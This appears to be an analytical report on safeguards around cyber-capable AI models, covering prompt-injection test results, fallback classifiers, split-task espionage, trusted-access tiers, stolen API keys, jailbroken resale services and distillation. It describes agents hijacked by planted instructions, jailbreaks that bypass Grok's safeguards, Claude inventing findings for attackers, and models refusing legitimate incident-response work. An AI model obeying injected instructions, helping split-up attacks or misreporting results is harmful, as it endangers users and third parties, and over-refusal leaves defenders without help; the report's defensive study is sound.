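On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, the defence rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra's defence rate against direct attacks was 99.99%. However, the attacks came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI had used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so part of the gain may come from training against similar attacks.

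Gray Swan, the security company that ran Anthropic's public jailbreak contest, ran an outside test of OpenAI's models using 1,810 attacks, which it selected because they had worked on several models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competitions that produced the attacks, in which contestants tried to make agents do things like steal data, destroy it or move money. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at a scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is big, but smaller than in the internal test.

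Anthropic's models did better on a nearly identical set of 1,804 attacks. The chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 6.5% for Fable 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, even without Anthropic's injection probes. The comparison with Astra is rough, because the companies' safeguards differ and the attacks may have been better suited to some developers' models than to others. But Gray Swan ran both tests, and the gap between Astra's 8.5% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% is large.

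All these attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which improves by training on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsers, Anthropic uses attacks that testers first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and allows 10 attempts at each scenario.

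| Setting | Fable 5, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 9.70% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 86.87% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 2.50% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 6.04% | 2.64% | 0% |

The figures are shares of attempts that succeeded. In 36 of the 40 coding scenarios, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once, even with the probes on. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because a real attacker could not normally train on the target's exact tasks. Even so, the result suggests that the 1.0% from the fixed attacks is not a reliable general measure of safety.

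The browsing result is the best in the table, but finding no successful attacks in 110 scenarios doesn't rule out risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, as much as about 2.7% of that set could still be vulnerable, by a statistical rule of thumb (3 ÷ 110).

### When one safeguard weakens another

In the coding tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 often set off its cyber classifiers, so the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. All the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. With the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which numbered 369 with the original attacker and 2,826 with the stronger one.

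Fallback, a safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the model, seems to have made users' agents easier for a third party to hijack. An earlier test supports this. When Anthropic ran a Shade attacker against Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but no fallback, 0.45% of coding attempts succeeded. In the later test of Fable 5, which had fallback, 9.70% succeeded. Anthropic changed parts of its testing in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, however, requests that fell back were no easier to hijack than the rest. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

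This matters for vetted users because Anthropic lifts the cyber classifiers for them. Their agents should seldom fall back to Opus 4.8 on security work, and would rely on the newer model's own resistance. That is probably an advantage, but the perfect record on 2,826 requests overstates it, because those requests had not set off a classifier. A Mythos agent would also have to handle the requests that did, including the ones that looked most like hacking. The stronger attacker also had some successes against Fable 5 itself, so models of this class are not immune.

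A more capable model does not necessarily resist prompt injection better. In Anthropic's June browser tests, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 without added safeguards, compared with 5.9% on the older Mythos Preview. Existing safeguards reduced the rate for Mythos 5 to 6.5%, and an updated set reduced it to zero across 129 scenarios.

### How small risks accumulate

An attacker can often try more than once. OpenAI's 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Suppose that every attempt is independent and every scenario equally difficult, and let *p* be the chance that a single attempt works. All 15 attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁵, so:

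1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.085

This gives a *p* of about 0.6%. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 2.1%. On these assumptions, an attacker who made 100 attempts on Astra would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

Neither assumption is true. Scenarios differ a great deal in difficulty. For Fable 5.1, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts by Gray Swan would succeed was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tasks that used software tools. Mythos 5's coding results were also uneven. Its success rate of 0.45% over 8,000 attempts is about 36 successes, and these fell in only 8 of the 40 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the successes would have been spread over about 24 of them.

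When a few scenarios are weak and the rest are strong, early attempts succeed against the weak ones and later attempts add fewer new successes. In the extreme case, every attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and none would succeed in the rest, so the chance of success would be 8.5% after one attempt or a hundred. Astra is presumably between this extreme and the case where every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Its average chance per attempt would then be above 0.6%, and its chance over 100 attempts below 45%. Fable 5's results fit this pattern. The success rate was 0.6% on one attempt and 6.5% within 15 attempts, lower than the 8.6% expected if every attempt had the same independent chance.

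Attempts are also not independent, because an attacker who can see why one failed can improve the next, which pushes the risk back up. The stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks, raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 56.87%. Outside a test, though, an attacker seldom sees how the agent responded or knows how its owner has set it up, and every failed attempt is another chance for somebody to notice the attack.

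Prompt injection is easier for attackers who do not care whom they hit. If a thousand agents each read one planted instruction, and each has the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's internal test, about two will follow it. An attacker who wants a restricted cyber model cannot rely on reaching so many agents, because only a small share of the world's agents belong to vetted security teams.

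## Split tasks, stolen accounts and misuse of vetted access

An attacker can use an ordinary-looking account instead of hijacking somebody's agent. The account may be the attacker's own, used for requests that each look harmless. It may also belong to a customer whose login details the attacker has stolen, or to a vetted professional who goes beyond the work the developer approved. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers all of these cases, along with attackers who combine permitted steps across different products and tools.

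Checking each request separately can miss an attack split across several requests, because many steps of an intrusion, such as looking for exposed machines, are also part of routine maintenance. Allowing every step could help an intruder carry out the whole attack, one request at a time.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

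The operators used software to divide each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and Claude lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose. The operators also lied about who they were and why they wanted the work done, and Claude could not check their claims.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second.

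This sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign, but only after it was under way. Over the next ten days the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. In 2025, Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but later models may make fewer such mistakes.

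Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account, which is its main weakness. Anthropic names no victims and gives no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise the same intruder. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace and pattern of requests but did not publish the calculation. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, is more cautious about attribution, listing the group as a "likely" China-linked actor. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in concluding that security teams should use more AI.

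None of this gives much reason to doubt that the campaign happened, because Anthropic could see the requests directly and was admitting that spies had used its own product. The claim that the AI acted autonomously deserves more caution, because people made the most important decisions.

Anthropic has since published more details that others can check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and gives indicators of compromise for several of them. It describes criminals, political activists and state-linked groups working in much the same way as the 2025 spies. All the cyber cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That is encouraging, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and Fable 5 had been on sale for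 less than three months when the period ended.

### Watching accounts over time

Checking an account's history can give much stronger evidence of an attack than checking a single request. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is only about 0.02%. If each request counts as separate evidence, the odds double every time, and the chance rises to about 9% after ten requests and 99% after twenty.

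Splitting the work among accounts weakens this evidence. If the same twenty requests came from ten accounts, each account would appear only about 0.04% likely to belong to an attacker, unless the developer could link the accounts. This is why OpenAI assesses whole operations.

OpenAI sets risk thresholds for accounts. An account that reaches one may get a closer automated review and sometimes a manual one. If OpenAI sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, it may act against dual-use work that would be acceptable in isolation.

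OpenAI's response depends on how worrying the pattern is. It may monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or remove access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. In the most serious cases, it suspends or bans the account. For users it considers high risk, it switches on Astra's stricter refusals and lets its monitors examine more of the surrounding activity.

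When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, many people may share the company's account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a user identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

Anthropic also bans accounts, and one of its studies drew on 832 that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. The study concluded that how well users organised AI into a larger operation, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. This is another reason to examine more than single answers. The number of bans does not show how much misuse went undetected, or how many banned users came back under other names.

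Account histories are least useful for judging security professionals. The hypothetical calculation depends on honest users seldom making suspicious requests, but penetration testers make them routinely. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

Monitoring over time depends on records. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users more permissive safeguards. By default, it also requires that people be able to review conversations that its automated systems flag.

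Security teams have good reasons to dislike having their conversations with AI models stored. The conversations may describe flaws the teams have not yet fixed or contain confidential material about their networks. Anyone who broke into the stored records could learn where many organisations were vulnerable.

An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement. For internal work, Anthropic now accepts organisations with a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. Storing them there could preserve much of the benefit of monitoring if Anthropic's systems can still examine the data when needed. A full exemption protects privacy better but leaves less evidence if somebody misuses the account.

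OpenAI does not grant zero data retention to trusted users by default, and treats it as a separate arrangement.

### OpenAI's tiers of trusted access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme determines what access each user gets under Daybreak. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three levels that applied in May: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and a more permissive version called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

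OpenAI illustrated the difference with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit demonstrating the flaw and offered defensive help instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but refused to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber did both. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable, so the main benefit to vetted users was fewer refusals.

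In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced and offensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Red members got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for checking exploits and researching vulnerabilities, while Blue members got GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says instead that Blue came with system-level safeguards. OpenAI's documentation suggests something in between, with "reduced refusals" for Blue but monitoring and the highest-risk blocks still in place.

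Individuals seeking access must verify their identity, and organisations may have to describe their security work and the workspace they will use. A large contract does not guarantee approval for the most permissive models. OpenAI also restricts access for organisations and countries it considers high risk.

Approved users must protect their accounts against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering login details on a fake website. An ordinary one-time code offers limited protection, because the victim may type that into the fake site too. Phishing-resistant methods use a physical key or a credential stored on a device, both of which work only on the genuine site. Individuals who do not turn on a phishing-resistant method get OpenAI's standard safeguards instead of Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI introduced the requirement in the spring, organisations could instead attest that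 their own login systems had equivalent protection.

OpenAI also forbids trusted users from reselling their access, building it into products for customers or otherwise passing it to third parties. Without this rule, one approved company could extend the relaxed safeguards to thousands of people OpenAI had never checked. OpenAI tells organisations to reserve a workspace for internal security work and keep customer traffic out of it.

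### What a stolen account would be worth

In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue let both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra complete a far larger share of security tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary safeguards | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating exploits to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

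Blue also raised both models to 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. But in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Blue. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the safeguards still block work outside the tier's purpose.

Somebody who stole a Blue account with access to Astra could therefore get about 38 times as many exploit demonstrations from a set of requests as an ordinary user, and about ten times as many completed red-team tasks. The 3.5% figure is reassuring about requests such as deploying malware, but less reassuring about a thief who mainly wants exploits and has other tools for the rest of an attack. It also excludes partial help, and OpenAI does not present it as a measure of jailbreak resistance.

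Few thieves could have obtained this combination in the first weeks after Astra's release. Fortune reported that the small group of testers with full access included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies, which avoids giving attackers a list of targets. A later version of OpenAI's help page lists Astra under standard safeguards and not among the models covered by Blue. The 92% figure is best read as a measure of what would be at risk if more people had access.

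An approved tester can also misuse their own account by attacking a system whose owner never agreed to a test. OpenAI's terms prohibit this, and monitoring may catch it, but only the system's owner can confirm whether they gave permission.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic reorganised its own scheme in October 2026. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each including the Mythos models with safeguards adjusted to the work that tier covers.

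| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
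| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer | None |

Every tier still prohibits extortion, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference. Anthropic also blocks any request in which the user states a malicious purpose, but competent criminals are unlikely to do so.

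Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations supply a business registration number and describe their work. Testing firms need further evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. Companies that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance.

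Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. Red Team Access requires background checks, phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds central login and malware protection on every device. Anthropic, working with the US government, reviews each application for that tier in depth. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users.

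Security firms need separate approval to use the programme for clients. In an approved service, the firm's own staff operate Claude and review the results, and the client never sees the model's raw output. Anthropic has also begun accepting applications for defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

The tiers make sense because the largest group of users gets the narrowest permissions. Defense Access is still a big change from April, when only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. By October an independent researcher with a paid Claude subscription could apply for Mythos and expect an answer in two days. Many more defenders can benefit, but attackers also have many more accounts to steal, and the checks on those accounts are lighter.

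Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest that they have the required controls. An attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection, because a firm may wrongly believe that all its devices are secure. Anthropic can enforce some rules itself, such as user limits and the expiry of login credentials, without relying on the customer's judgement.

### Stolen keys and borrowed identities

Thieves often look for API keys, strings of characters that let a program use a model on a customer's account. A copied key works without a password or a second login check. Thieves find keys that customers have accidentally exposed in public code and apps, or steal them during other intrusions. Anthropic reports that thieves can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at the victim's expense, and hide their identity, since the activity appears under the victim's name.

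Thieves can use a stolen key for weeks. According to Anthropic, criminals it associates with the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Neither case involved Mythos, but they suggest that a thief might also have weeks to use a more permissive account. Astra produced a working exploit for the public release of a browser in 41 hours, so three weeks would be ample time for similar work if nobody noticed.

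Anthropic has responded by making keys expire sooner. Defense Access allows only keys that last no more than seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow no keys at all. Anthropic recommends instead giving programs short-lived credentials tied to the organisation's own login system. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a copied key, but a thief who keeps control of a victim's computer may be able to steal each replacement, so the higher tiers also have requirements for devices and networks.

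Some criminals have tried to reach restricted models directly. One Russian-speaking group used prompt injection to obtain several developers' API keys from a company that evaluates AI systems. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It said its goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen ways to reach it. Anthropic says that all of them failed and that the group never broke into Anthropic's own systems.

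The same group took over verified sessions at other services after its victims had completed genuine identity checks. Anthropic does not report anybody doing this to its Cyber Verification Program, but the case suggests that a photo ID and a live picture are better evidence of who was present at sign-up than of who is using the account later.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a separate group, members of a private online forum, had apparently been using the restricted model Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's finding that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

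Anthropic told Agence France-Presse that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment. Anthropic's statement confirms the investigation but not the access, though the demonstration makes the access likely.

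David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access at the companies in the programme and that a leak "was bound to happen". His reasoning is plausible because small individual risks add up. If 5,000 people each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was the ease of the first leak. An online group got in with a contractor's help, which shows that the vendor's controls failed but gives little evidence of who else got in.

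### Reselling jailbroken access

People without their own account can pay someone else for access. In 2026 the security company ThreatDown examined a service that advertises an AI with no restrictions for $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that the service had no model of its own. Code on its website listed xAI's Grok as the main model, and the service used a jailbreak to bypass Grok's safeguards. It also offered Claude for long documents, though ThreatDown could not tell how the operators obtained it.

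The business does not appear large. It claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user, but nobody has verified these figures. The code listed versions of Grok 3, an old model by 2026, and ThreatDown did not measure how useful the answers were to criminals. The service is therefore evidence of a market for jailbroken access, but not of a leak of the strongest cyber capabilities.

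Similar products existed a year earlier. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* described tools based on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Neither xAI nor Mistral responded to The Record's questions.

A resale service lets many customers use a jailbreak they could not have found themselves. It is also hard to shut down, because each supplier sees only part of the business. The model's developer sees a customer's requests, the payment company sees a cryptocurrency transfer, and the web host sees traffic. ThreatDown argues that no single company can act on the whole operation. The developer can still disrupt the service considerably by closing its account, because the service would then have to find another model.

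Buyers take risks as well. Anthropic found a group selling cheap access to Claude that secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole its customers' Claude login details and sold them to other resellers.

### Defenders' complaints and the case for verification

Many security professionals think developers have made legitimate work too hard. Axios reported in August that the leading models were refusing defenders' requests at high rates. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post on Cisco's Talos security blog, that analysts have to go back to working by hand after each refusal, which can be damaging during an attack.

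Bianco's main example is the response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, but lost time doing so. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the expertise to do this. He wants security teams to measure how often their models refuse and have a replacement ready, or to start with a model that does not refuse.

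He also argues that attackers avoid this burden entirely because they can choose open models with few restrictions. That is true of some attackers, but the thieves who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude evidently thought it offered something that open models did not. Others stole keys and paid for jailbreaks. Safeguards on the best models do make attackers' work harder, although they do not stop an attacker who is content with a weaker model.

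Developers answer the complaint by verifying users. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue removed the obstacles to finding and patching flaws and most of the obstacles to proving that they were real. OpenAI chose the test tasks, so analysts may meet more obstacles in their daily work. Anthropic warns that even approved users will sometimes be blocked by mistake. Still, defenders who pass an identity check can get most of the help they would get if the safeguards were removed for everyone, without anonymous attackers getting it too.

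A two-day review is quick for a team that applies in advance, but too slow to help one already under attack. Organisations that have never needed advanced security tools are the least likely to have applied, and they may also be the least prepared for an intrusion. Neither company's published rules describe emergency access for victims who have not yet been verified.

Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not the tier that covers penetration testing and exploit development. To qualify, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and produce evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to exclude a criminal with a newly registered company, but they also exclude a capable self-taught tester who has just started a business.

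According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic also considers whether an organisation's legal environment could force it to hand over access. A hospital's security team might be honest and still fail this test because its government could demand access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

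Foreign operators of power grids and banks need to pass a review involving the US government to get access to the highest tier. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Organisations that do not qualify for any tier can still use the public models to review code and repair known flaws, but those models may block them when they analyse malware or check whether an exploit works.

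## Distillation and the leakage of sensitive outputs

Account checks limit who can use a restricted model, but they don't control what happens to its answers afterwards. Those answers can leak capability in two ways. A competitor may collect millions of them, nearly all harmless, and use them to train another model. A single answer may also be dangerous by itself because it describes an unpatched software flaw or a new weakness in the mathematics behind encryption.

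### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's answers to a large set of prompts. The student reads each answer one token at a time and assigns a probability, *p*, to the token that the teacher wrote next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of −ln *p* over all the tokens. This penalty is about 4.6 for a token the student gave a 1% chance and about 0.7 for one it gave a 50% chance. After training on enough text, the student writes much as the teacher would. To do that on new problems, it has to acquire some of the skill that produced the answers, which it can do without access to the teacher's weights.

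Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a lab does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. The original model's written reasoning is the most valuable training material, because it includes the steps to an answer as well as the answer itself.

Distillation does not automatically transfer the original model's safeguards to the student model. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the original developer's servers, so training on the model's answers does not reproduce them. A student could learn to imitate refusals, but only if its developer includes them in the training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections.

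### What can transfer when the dangerous answers are blocked

A lab that distills Fable 5 trains on answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 for the subjects Anthropic restricts, because blocked requests fall back to that model. For ordinary programming, the lab trains on answers from Fable 5 itself, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5.

How much cyber capability a model could gain from a restricted model's harmless answers depends on how far hacking relies on general skill. Finding a flaw requires reading code closely and predicting what it will do with unexpected input. Debugging requires the same skills, so a model trained on harmless answers could gain a good deal of cyber capability. Those answers seem less likely to include specialised knowledge, such as how to defeat a browser's protections.

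In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), Anthropic says its researchers found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous cyber or biological capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic does not give the size of the gain, so the distilled model could be only slightly better at hacking or could approach Mythos 5.

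A distilled model that starts out weaker than its teacher may later match or surpass it, because the developer can keep training the copy. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cyber skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example.

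### The disclosures of 2026

On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing the Chinese lab DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said in the memo that it had detected new methods designed to evade its defences, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

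Anthropic followed on 23 February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns, bringing the number of labs it had accused to seven.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
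| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | – |

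The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already accused the company in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

These counts overstate how much text the labs copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and other labs had Claude grade answers or write software. Some of the growth since February may also reflect better detection.

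Outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic based those it made in February on IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It also uses the campaigns to argue for stricter limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. OpenAI's similar accusation makes the general claim more believable, but the figures come only from Anthropic.

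The campaigns also harmed the Chinese labs' own customers. Anthropic found customers' names, company data and working passwords in requests to Claude, and the customers probably did not know their data had been sent there.

### How governments responded

The April memorandum came from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, he warned that distillation lets foreign developers undercut American companies on price and deliberately remove security protections.

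In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which lists six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it.

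The advisory contains at least one error. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were both released after that period. The error does not refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. This matters for restricted models because Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5. If the agencies are right, a Chinese lab has already trained on outputs from those weights. The skills the agencies say Moonshot was after include software engineering and mathematics but not cybersecurity.

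*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

### Whether anyone has copied cyber ability

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's account of how Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. Zhipu reportedly tried Fable first but gave up because the cyber safeguards were spoiling its results. It then turned to another American developer's top model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched specifically because they thought those two models had weaker safeguards.

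Anthropic built its cyber classifiers to stop hackers, but they also seem to have hindered Zhipu's distillation effort. Anthropic has also seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not publicly available. Zhipu did not abandon its project, however, and strong safeguards on one company's model are of limited use if a competitor sells a model with similar skills and weaker safeguards.

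It is harder to establish whether the copying worked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) states as fact that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of American models, and GLM-5.3 is certainly capable. By Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But on ExploitBench, which tests exploit-building, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

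One would expect that pattern if general skill had transferred but the blocked material had not, or if a good model had not yet caught up on the hardest task. Zhipu says the cyber skills emerged during post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. Developers usually distil at that stage, so this doesn't settle whether the skills came from distillation.

An earlier suspicion is no better supported. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that the previous version, GLM-5.2, might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The American agencies also say that the company distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, but that claim about the data it collected does not establish what its model learned.

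There is therefore good reason to think that Zhipu tried to copy cyber ability, but no one has published a measurement of how much it obtained. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the collected answers and one without, and compare their cyber scores.

GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Distillation may have contributed to this weakness, but Zhipu could have added stronger safeguards afterwards, whatever its training data.

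### Defences against copying

Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for detecting distillation when it launched Fable 5. They detect patterns across requests, since a single request in a distillation campaign usually looks harmless. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It also tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

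Developers also defend against distillation by making a model's answers less useful for training. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Fable 5.1 restricts how new developer accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. In October Anthropic said that copiers were extracting "10 to 100 times" less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

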